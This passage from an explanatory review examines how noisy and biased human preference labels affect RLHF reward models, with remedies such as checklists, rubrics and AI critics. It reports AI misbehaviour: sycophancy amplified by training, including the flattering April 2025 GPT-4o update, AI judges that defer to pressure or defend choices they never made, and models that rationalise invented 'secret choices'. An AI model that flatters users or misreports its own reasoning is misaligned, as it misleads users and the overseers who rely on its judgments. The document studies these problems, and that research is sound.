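Shen and colleagues also found that the probabilities the reward models assigned moved towards 50% as the flip rate rose, and the models did not start to prefer the wrong outputs with confidence. Similarly, Wu found that DeBERTa's confident correct rankings fell from 39% of test pairs to almost none at a flip rate of 50%, but its confident wrong rankings did not increase. Both results match the formula for random mistakes.

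*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) simulates raters with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, using up to 300,000 comparisons. In the noisy version, the model chose at random according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it made mistakes most often on close pairs. The noise changed 33.6% of the labels. When smaller reward models were trained on these labels, the gains from best-of-N selection still grew with the number of comparisons.

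The gains grew slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that quantity by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues also suspect that noisy labels require more data before the pattern becomes clear.

The 70-billion-parameter model both supplied the labels and judged the results. This was reasonable because the experiment tested how well a reward model can recover a known preference from noisy votes, and the large model's preference was the right answer by definition. In a real project, the developer wants outputs that meet the request, and raters may on average prefer something else, however many votes the developer collects.

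In all the experiments, random mistakes mainly wasted data, at least until they became very common. A developer can't infer from this how much harm unchecked labels do, because raters who skip the check can share a preference, as Tom and Omar did, which biases their mistakes in the same direction.

### How a preference for agreement grows

One such bias is toward *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) considers replies that either agree with a user's false belief or correct it, and shows mathematically when a bias in preference labels will make a model agree more often.

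Shapira and colleagues focus on comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one. For each pair, they take the reward gap that fits the raters' votes, then average the gaps across pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters accurately and the average gap favours agreement, the reward model will on average give agreeing replies a higher reward than correcting ones. Gentle optimisation against that reward then makes the language model more sycophantic.

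The reward can lean towards correction even when agreement wins a majority in most pairs, because a few lopsided votes can outweigh many close ones. Suppose agreement wins 55% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% in the tenth, where the false belief is dangerous and nearly every rater notices the problem. The gaps are 0.20 in each of the nine and −2.94 in the tenth, so the average is −0.11 and the reward leans towards correction.

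Strong optimisation is less predictable because it depends on the highest rewards. If a few replies that agree with a user's false belief have exceptionally high scores, a language model can become more sycophantic even though correcting replies score better on average. The effect also depends on the original model, since there is little agreement to amplify if it almost never agrees with that belief.

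Shapira and colleagues measured how common the problem is by adding a user's wrong belief, such as a suggested wrong answer, to factual questions. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average reward. As *N* grew, best-of-N selection produced more sycophantic answers on those prompts and fewer on the others.

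So the reward models favoured correction most of the time, and optimising against them often made answers more truthful. The experiment used reward models that were already trained, so it doesn't show that raters caused the lean. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred replies that matched a user's beliefs, even after the researchers accounted for truthfulness. They derive their own link between biased labels and biased rewards mathematically, assuming unlimited data and a reward model that can fit any pattern.

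A rater might favour an agreeing reply because it seems kinder, or because the rater shares the false belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem of shared beliefs is worst when the person who wrote the request also rates the replies. Someone who believes a wrong answer enough to put it in a question is less likely to notice when a reply repeats the mistake. Anthropic's crowdworkers rated replies to their own messages, as chatbot users do. An independent rater might catch the mistake, but would know less about what the user wanted.

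### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback sometimes favours more agreeable replies, and OpenAI thinks this feedback was "likely amplifying the shift". In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had more simply blamed too much focus on "short-term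 feedback".

Besides adding user ratings, the update changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed. The company gives no estimate of how much the ratings contributed, and it published no experiment that removed only the ratings.

OpenAI also does not claim that users failed to check the replies. A user who clicks thumbs-up on a flattering answer may have missed an error because there was no second reply to compare it with, or may have enjoyed the flattery. The case is therefore weak evidence about how users judged the replies, though it is good evidence that a bias in their ratings can carry over into a widely used product.

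OpenAI's tests before the release also failed to stop it. The company had no evaluation specifically for sycophancy, and its other behavioural evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it, largely because a small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had judged their reaction partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had added to the training, so a preference for agreeable replies would have made the update look like an improvement.

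## Changes to the rating task that have been tested

Tom, Ruth and Omar all voted for a lamp description without a price, but the same change to the form might not correct all three votes. Tom has to notice that the price is missing. Ruth already noticed, so she needs a place to record the omission and a reason to count it in her vote. Omar needs something that stops him from excusing the omission because he likes the output. Researchers have tested some remedies on human raters and others only on AI judges, and several are still proposals.

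### Turning the request into a checklist

With a checklist, Tom would have to answer directly whether the description states the price, and Ruth would have a box to tick. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits 500 requests into 2,250 yes-or-no questions of this kind. One request was for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, half of them positive, followed by a two-sentence summary. It became eight questions, including whether each review was just one sentence long. A model's score is the share of all questions answered yes, and even a small deviation counts as a no.

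Three experts judged outputs from five models, first with an overall score from 1 to 5 and then with the questions. They agreed more closely on the questions, particularly for complicated requests, which had about six requirements each. Qin and colleagues put the overall scores first so that the questions could not influence them. This order also meant that the experts had already read every output when they reached the questions, which may explain some of the closer agreement.

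*Rethinking Scientific Summarization Evaluation* (2024) also found that people scored summaries more consistently when they judged them piece by piece. The extra work did not change the ranking of the summarising systems. Neither study shows that raters caught more errors, since raters can agree and still miss the same ones.

A checklist also has to affect the training data. OpenAI's question about constraints did so only when it changed a contractor's ranking. Under the *InFoBench* score, the polished lamp description would automatically lose a third of its marks. Developers have started to train models on scores like these. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which this produced better instruction following than a reward model trained on preferences.

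The score depends on what the list includes. "Lamp, $45" would get full marks for being under 150 words, naming no brand and stating the price, although no shop owner would want it. Even careful list-makers disagree about what to include. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, used two sets of scoring rules for the same school essays, one that awards marks for writing conventions and one that tells raters to ignore them.

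### Lawyers with and without a rubric

Explicit criteria can also displace good overall judgement. Yang and colleagues tested this with 51 practising lawyers and 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a summary for a client. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for outputs at three levels of quality: excellent, good and intermediate. For some tasks, each lawyer scored three outputs one at a time with a rubric, a detailed list of criteria that other legal experts had written. For the rest, the lawyer chose the better output from each pair.

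| Measure | Scoring with a rubric | Choosing between two outputs |
|---|---|---|
| How often the output from the higher level came out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Match with the intended order after pooling the lawyers (1 is perfect) | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The second row makes the difference look larger because it pools about 17 lawyers per task. A group of 17 will usually show a clear majority for the right output when 67% of judgments favour it, but often won't when 54% do.

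Length explains much of the advantage. The outputs from higher levels were generally longer, so Yang and colleagues regenerated some of the weaker outputs to be longer than the stronger ones. From 300 of these comparisons, they estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for better work. If that applies to all the comparisons, the 66.9% would fall to about 56%, close to the result with rubrics. This adjustment may be too large, because a longer legal memo can be better by covering more. Length may also have influenced the rubric scores.

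The rubrics also often failed to distinguish between outputs from different levels. When Yang and colleagues compared such outputs on a single criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. The criteria apparently covered things that most of the outputs did equally well or badly. A rubric aimed at the differences between the levels might have worked better.

Lawyers with a rubric saw one output at a time, while those without one saw two, so the experiment can't show how well lawyers would do if they compared two outputs with the criteria in front of them. Yang and colleagues suggest using rubrics this way, as a guide to comparison instead of a scoring method. For the lamp, Maya would check each description against the three requirements and then make an overall choice.

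### Writing down the criteria first

Omar can still decide that the price is unimportant when he is given a checklist that someone else wrote. He might find this harder if he had written "must state the price" before he saw either description. Wu similarly recommends that raters state their decision criteria before they commit to a choice, but did not test this.

People often can't list everything they care about in advance. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) found that developers kept revising their criteria as they graded outputs, a pattern it calls *criteria drift*. Reading the outputs helped them work out what they wanted. The paper recommends letting people regrade earlier outputs when their criteria change.

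*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also reports that people refined and added criteria after reading outputs, but asks how much of this was real improvement and how much was a reaction to the particular outputs. Maya and Omar differ in the same way. Both excused the missing price, but Maya did so because of a sketch in the request, and Omar because he liked the output.

A rating form could let raters change their criteria but keep a record of the changes. Raters would write their criteria, read the outputs, and then mark any criterion they wanted to drop and explain why. If they mostly dropped criteria that their preferred output had failed, that would be some evidence of after-the-fact justification. A proper test would also need outputs with planted failures and a comparison group that wrote no criteria, to show whether the extra step improves the labels.

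### Help from an AI critic

An AI model could read each output first and point out its faults, so that the rater would not have to find them alone. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes this for people who rate Community Notes, the user-written corrections to posts on the social network X. AI systems would argue for and against a note's claims, and the rater would judge the arguments. The aim is to stop people from approving a note just because it sounds persuasive.

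*ExCritique* (2026) tested an interface that visualizes AI-written explanations and their quality scores. In a short, timed task, people identified more of the problematic explanations with it than with a baseline tool. The interface helped people look for faults themselves rather than giving them an AI's verdict.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on a trial of written AI critiques of scientific papers at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. In 320 written comments, people generally valued how thorough and actionable the reviews were, but complained about factual errors, misreadings and nitpicking. The reviews' length also created extra work for authors and other reviewers.

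A critique can mislead even if every statement in it is true. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a feasibility study suggesting that a detailed AI critique influences which issues human supervisors attend to. If a critic wrote three accurate sentences about the plain lamp description's clumsy style and never mentioned the price, Tom would feel surer of the wrong choice. Omar might take his excuse from the critique, much as the specialists in causal inference repeated an AI agent's talking points when they defended their decisions.

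None of these studies asked people to choose between two chatbot replies. A good test of whether critiques help such raters would plant errors in the replies, then have the critic miss some of them and report others that aren't there. Otherwise, raters who just copied an accurate critic would look like careful checkers.

### Reasons that someone has to use

Companies could ask every rater for a written reason, but most don't. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Through the Judge's Eyes* that writing out reasoning takes far longer than giving a label, that most rating software has no place for it, and that it is hard to motivate people to do it well. Written reasons are also of limited value if raters can just write "Good response. I like it", as some did in Wu's experiment. Asking for reasons may even do harm, since people who explained a real choice between faces came to favour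 that choice more strongly.

Zhang and colleagues use AI to fill in the missing reasons. A model reads an item several times, each time writing out its reasoning and giving a rating. The researchers keep the reasoning only when the model's rating matches the human's. AI raters agreed better with people after they were trained on this reasoning, and also when the researchers used it to help rewrite the raters' instructions.

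But this procedure selects reasons because they lead to a known answer, as Omar did. If Tom gave the polished description five out of five, the procedure would keep reasoning that praised its lively style, and could also keep a clever argument for leaving out prices, even if Tom had thought of neither. Zhang and colleagues accept that a matching rating doesn't guarantee matching reasoning. They suggest that the rewritten instructions might also help human raters, but did not test this.

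*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) makes written reasons harder to fake by using them to correct the output. Annotators critique an AI's description of a video, and a model then revises the description based on the critique. A vague critique would leave the errors in place. The critique has to identify every error and explain how to fix it, so the annotator has to find the errors first. This suits tasks where the aim is to repair an output, but it would take much more work than a click when raters only have to choose the better output.

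A cheaper option is to check whether raters' reasons fit their labels. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* proposes having an AI estimate the rating implied by a reviewer's comments and flag any mismatch with the rating the reviewer gave. That could catch a rater who clicked the wrong button, but not Omar, because his reason fits his label.

### Training raters and rewording the question

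Ruth saw the missing price and voted for the polished description anyway, so a company could try telling her more clearly what to judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instructions can change the standard people judge by. Participants watched two short paths through a simple delivery game and chose between them. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for a coin and gained 50 for reaching the destination.

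Two sensible ways to judge a path are to count the points it collected (the *partial return*) and to measure how far its decisions fell short of the best possible ones (the *regret*). In a short clip, a vehicle that detours for coins may collect more points than one that heads for the destination, although its decisions are worse.

| Change | Did choices move towards points collected? | Did choices move towards better decisions? |
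|---|---|---|
| Showing people the relevant figure for each path | Yes | Yes |
| Training people to apply the standard | Yes | Yes |
| Training people in one game, then testing them in another | Yes | No clear change |
| Rewording the question | Slightly | Too little to be significant |

The first experiment had about 40 people in each group, and the others had only nine or ten. Showing people the figures also requires researchers to know the right answer already, and a company collecting preferences doesn't know it. Training is more realistic, but it carried over to a new game only for the easier standard. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning another game tired people out.

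Rewording the question takes almost no effort, but the effects were small when researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question meant to encourage one standard significantly shifted choices towards a different standard, so a company would need to test a new wording before relying on it.

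Raters who follow instructions don't always produce a better reward function. In one study, people trained to count points made choices that fitted that standard more closely, but the reward functions learned from those choices performed worse than those learned from untrained people's choices. Training people to judge decisions improved the learned reward functions.

The equivalent for the lamp would be to ask raters "Which description meets the request better?" and tell them to consider style only when both meet it. This might well change Ruth's vote, but it couldn't help Tom unless it also made him look for the price. The game doesn't show how large the effect would be for text, where raters have no score to calculate.

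Raters are also influenced by what they think a system can do. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) gave people different impressions of a driving agent's abilities and found that this shifted their preferences. Someone who doubts that a car can take a corner at speed may prefer that it slow down. A rater who believes that AI models can't count words might forgive a description of 160 words. A company could reduce this effect by telling raters what the model can do, although that might also make them trust it too much.

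### Check items and hidden repeats

Companies can also try to remove careless raters without changing the rating form. A common method is to mix in pairs with a known answer. Dandekar and colleagues used pairs in which one option was clearly bad, and kept 146 of their 259 participants after filtering.

An output written for a different request is a convenient but easy check. Hosking and colleagues' raters scored such outputs lower more than 97% of the time. If a company uses five of these checks and requires a correct answer on each, a rater who clicks at random has about a 3% chance of passing, and a rater who is right 97% of the time has an 86% chance. The checks would remove nearly all random clicking, but they would also exclude about one in seven reasonable raters.

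Tom would pass all five, because he reads the outputs and would notice a description of a kettle. A check could catch him by pairing a polished output that breaks one requirement with a plain output that meets them all. The company would also need pairs in which the polished output is correct, or raters could pass by always choosing the plainer one.

Hidden repeats show a rater the same pair again later, so they need no answer key. They can expose guessing, but a rater who judges by taste instead of checking the request would still pass if that taste is stable. It is also unclear whether removing inconsistent raters makes the remaining labels more accurate, as with Ghafouri and colleagues' ratings of harm.

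Neither kind of check deals well with a condition that affects all raters at once, such as the stress that *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* considers. If a whole team is under stress, its members could be consistent and agree with each other but still be biased in the same direction.

The paper, published in September 2026, proposes a way to test whether such stress shifts what raters reward. It sets out five predictions and how large an effect would have to be to count as support. Testing some of them requires data that only companies hold. Public datasets sometimes include timestamps, but they usually lack records of workload, breaks or what a rater had read earlier in the shift. The planned pilot study would instead look for signs of such a shift in the outputs of public models, such as unusually strong and early emotional validation. Even a clear pattern would not show that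 stressed raters caused it, since a model could learn the same habit from other text.

### Replacing the rater with an AI judge

An AI judge doesn't get tired and can apply a long checklist cheaply. But Wu's experiments suggest that AI judges can also defend choices they did not make. Wu had 15 models choose between replies in 200 pairs from HH-RLHF and explain their choices. Wu then sent a follow-up message that calmly referred to the other reply as the one the model had preferred and asked for more detail.

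Nine of the models accepted this false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. In one case from the pilot, DeepSeek-V3 called a reply "unhelpful and repetitive", but when Wu thanked it for choosing that reply, it wrote that the reply was stronger because it directly addressed the user's request.

The low rates are less impressive because each model could read its earlier answer in the conversation. Wu therefore repeated the test with models that had given only a letter, without an explanation. Acceptance rose significantly for four of the 15 models, and DeepSeek-R1's rate went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six stayed close to perfect. The letter was still in the conversation, so a model that accepted the false statement contradicted an answer it could still read, whereas Wu's human raters had no such record in front of them.

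Explicit pressure had a much larger effect. Wu correctly stated the model's choice, then wrote that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across the 13 models that took this test as designed, the median acceptance rate was 91.4%. The message contained no argument, so a model that changed its answer nine times out of ten was mostly deferring to the person. Changing the answer is not always a mistake, though, since many HH-RLHF pairs are close and people often disagree about them.

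Wu concludes that AI judges offer no remedy for the weaknesses of human raters, which is a stronger conclusion than the experiment supports. A developer who uses an AI judge normally asks for one label and records it, without telling the judge what it chose or pressing it to reconsider. As in the experiment with people, the manipulation came after the choice, so it doesn't show whether the judge had checked either reply against the request.

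The finding that judges gave in more often when their preference was weak also needs careful interpretation. Wu counted a preference as strong if it matched the original human label and weak if it did not. This doesn't directly measure confidence, since a judge can be confident and still disagree with a crowdworker.

All 15 models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. *Jagged Judges* (2026) puts AI judges through a wider range of pressure tests, using the same items and criteria across six datasets, and uses changes of verdict to measure a judge's reliability. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) studied how models report a secret choice among ten options. The models gave about 99.9% of the probability to a choice that was already in the conversation, but their later answers were spread across the options when there was none, so a model that then named a "secret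 choice" was not recalling one. The paper warns that a model's later explanation can rationalise a choice without having caused it. The same applies to an AI judge that gives its label before its reasons.

Seeing an earlier answer can also make a judge less likely to change it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model was biased towards keeping an answer it could see was its own. The bias disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model. The tested model then switched answers 33.2% of the time with the earlier answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden. A developer who wants a second opinion from the same model should therefore hide its first answer.

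Checklists seem to help AI judges agree with each other. *CheckEval* (2025) broke criteria into yes-or-no questions and raised average agreement among 12 models by 0.45. But Yang and colleagues found that, like the lawyers, all eight AI judges they tested picked out the higher-quality legal work more often when they compared outputs than when they scored them with rubrics.

The closest test of checking comes from *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), which compared AI judges with three experts on 100 samples. When the experts found that an output broke a requirement, the AI judges agreed 89% to 98% of the time. The judges did not do equally well on requirements the experts thought were met. A judge that marks failures too readily will catch most of the real ones, so the high agreement rate doesn't show that the judges could tell a met requirement from a broken one.
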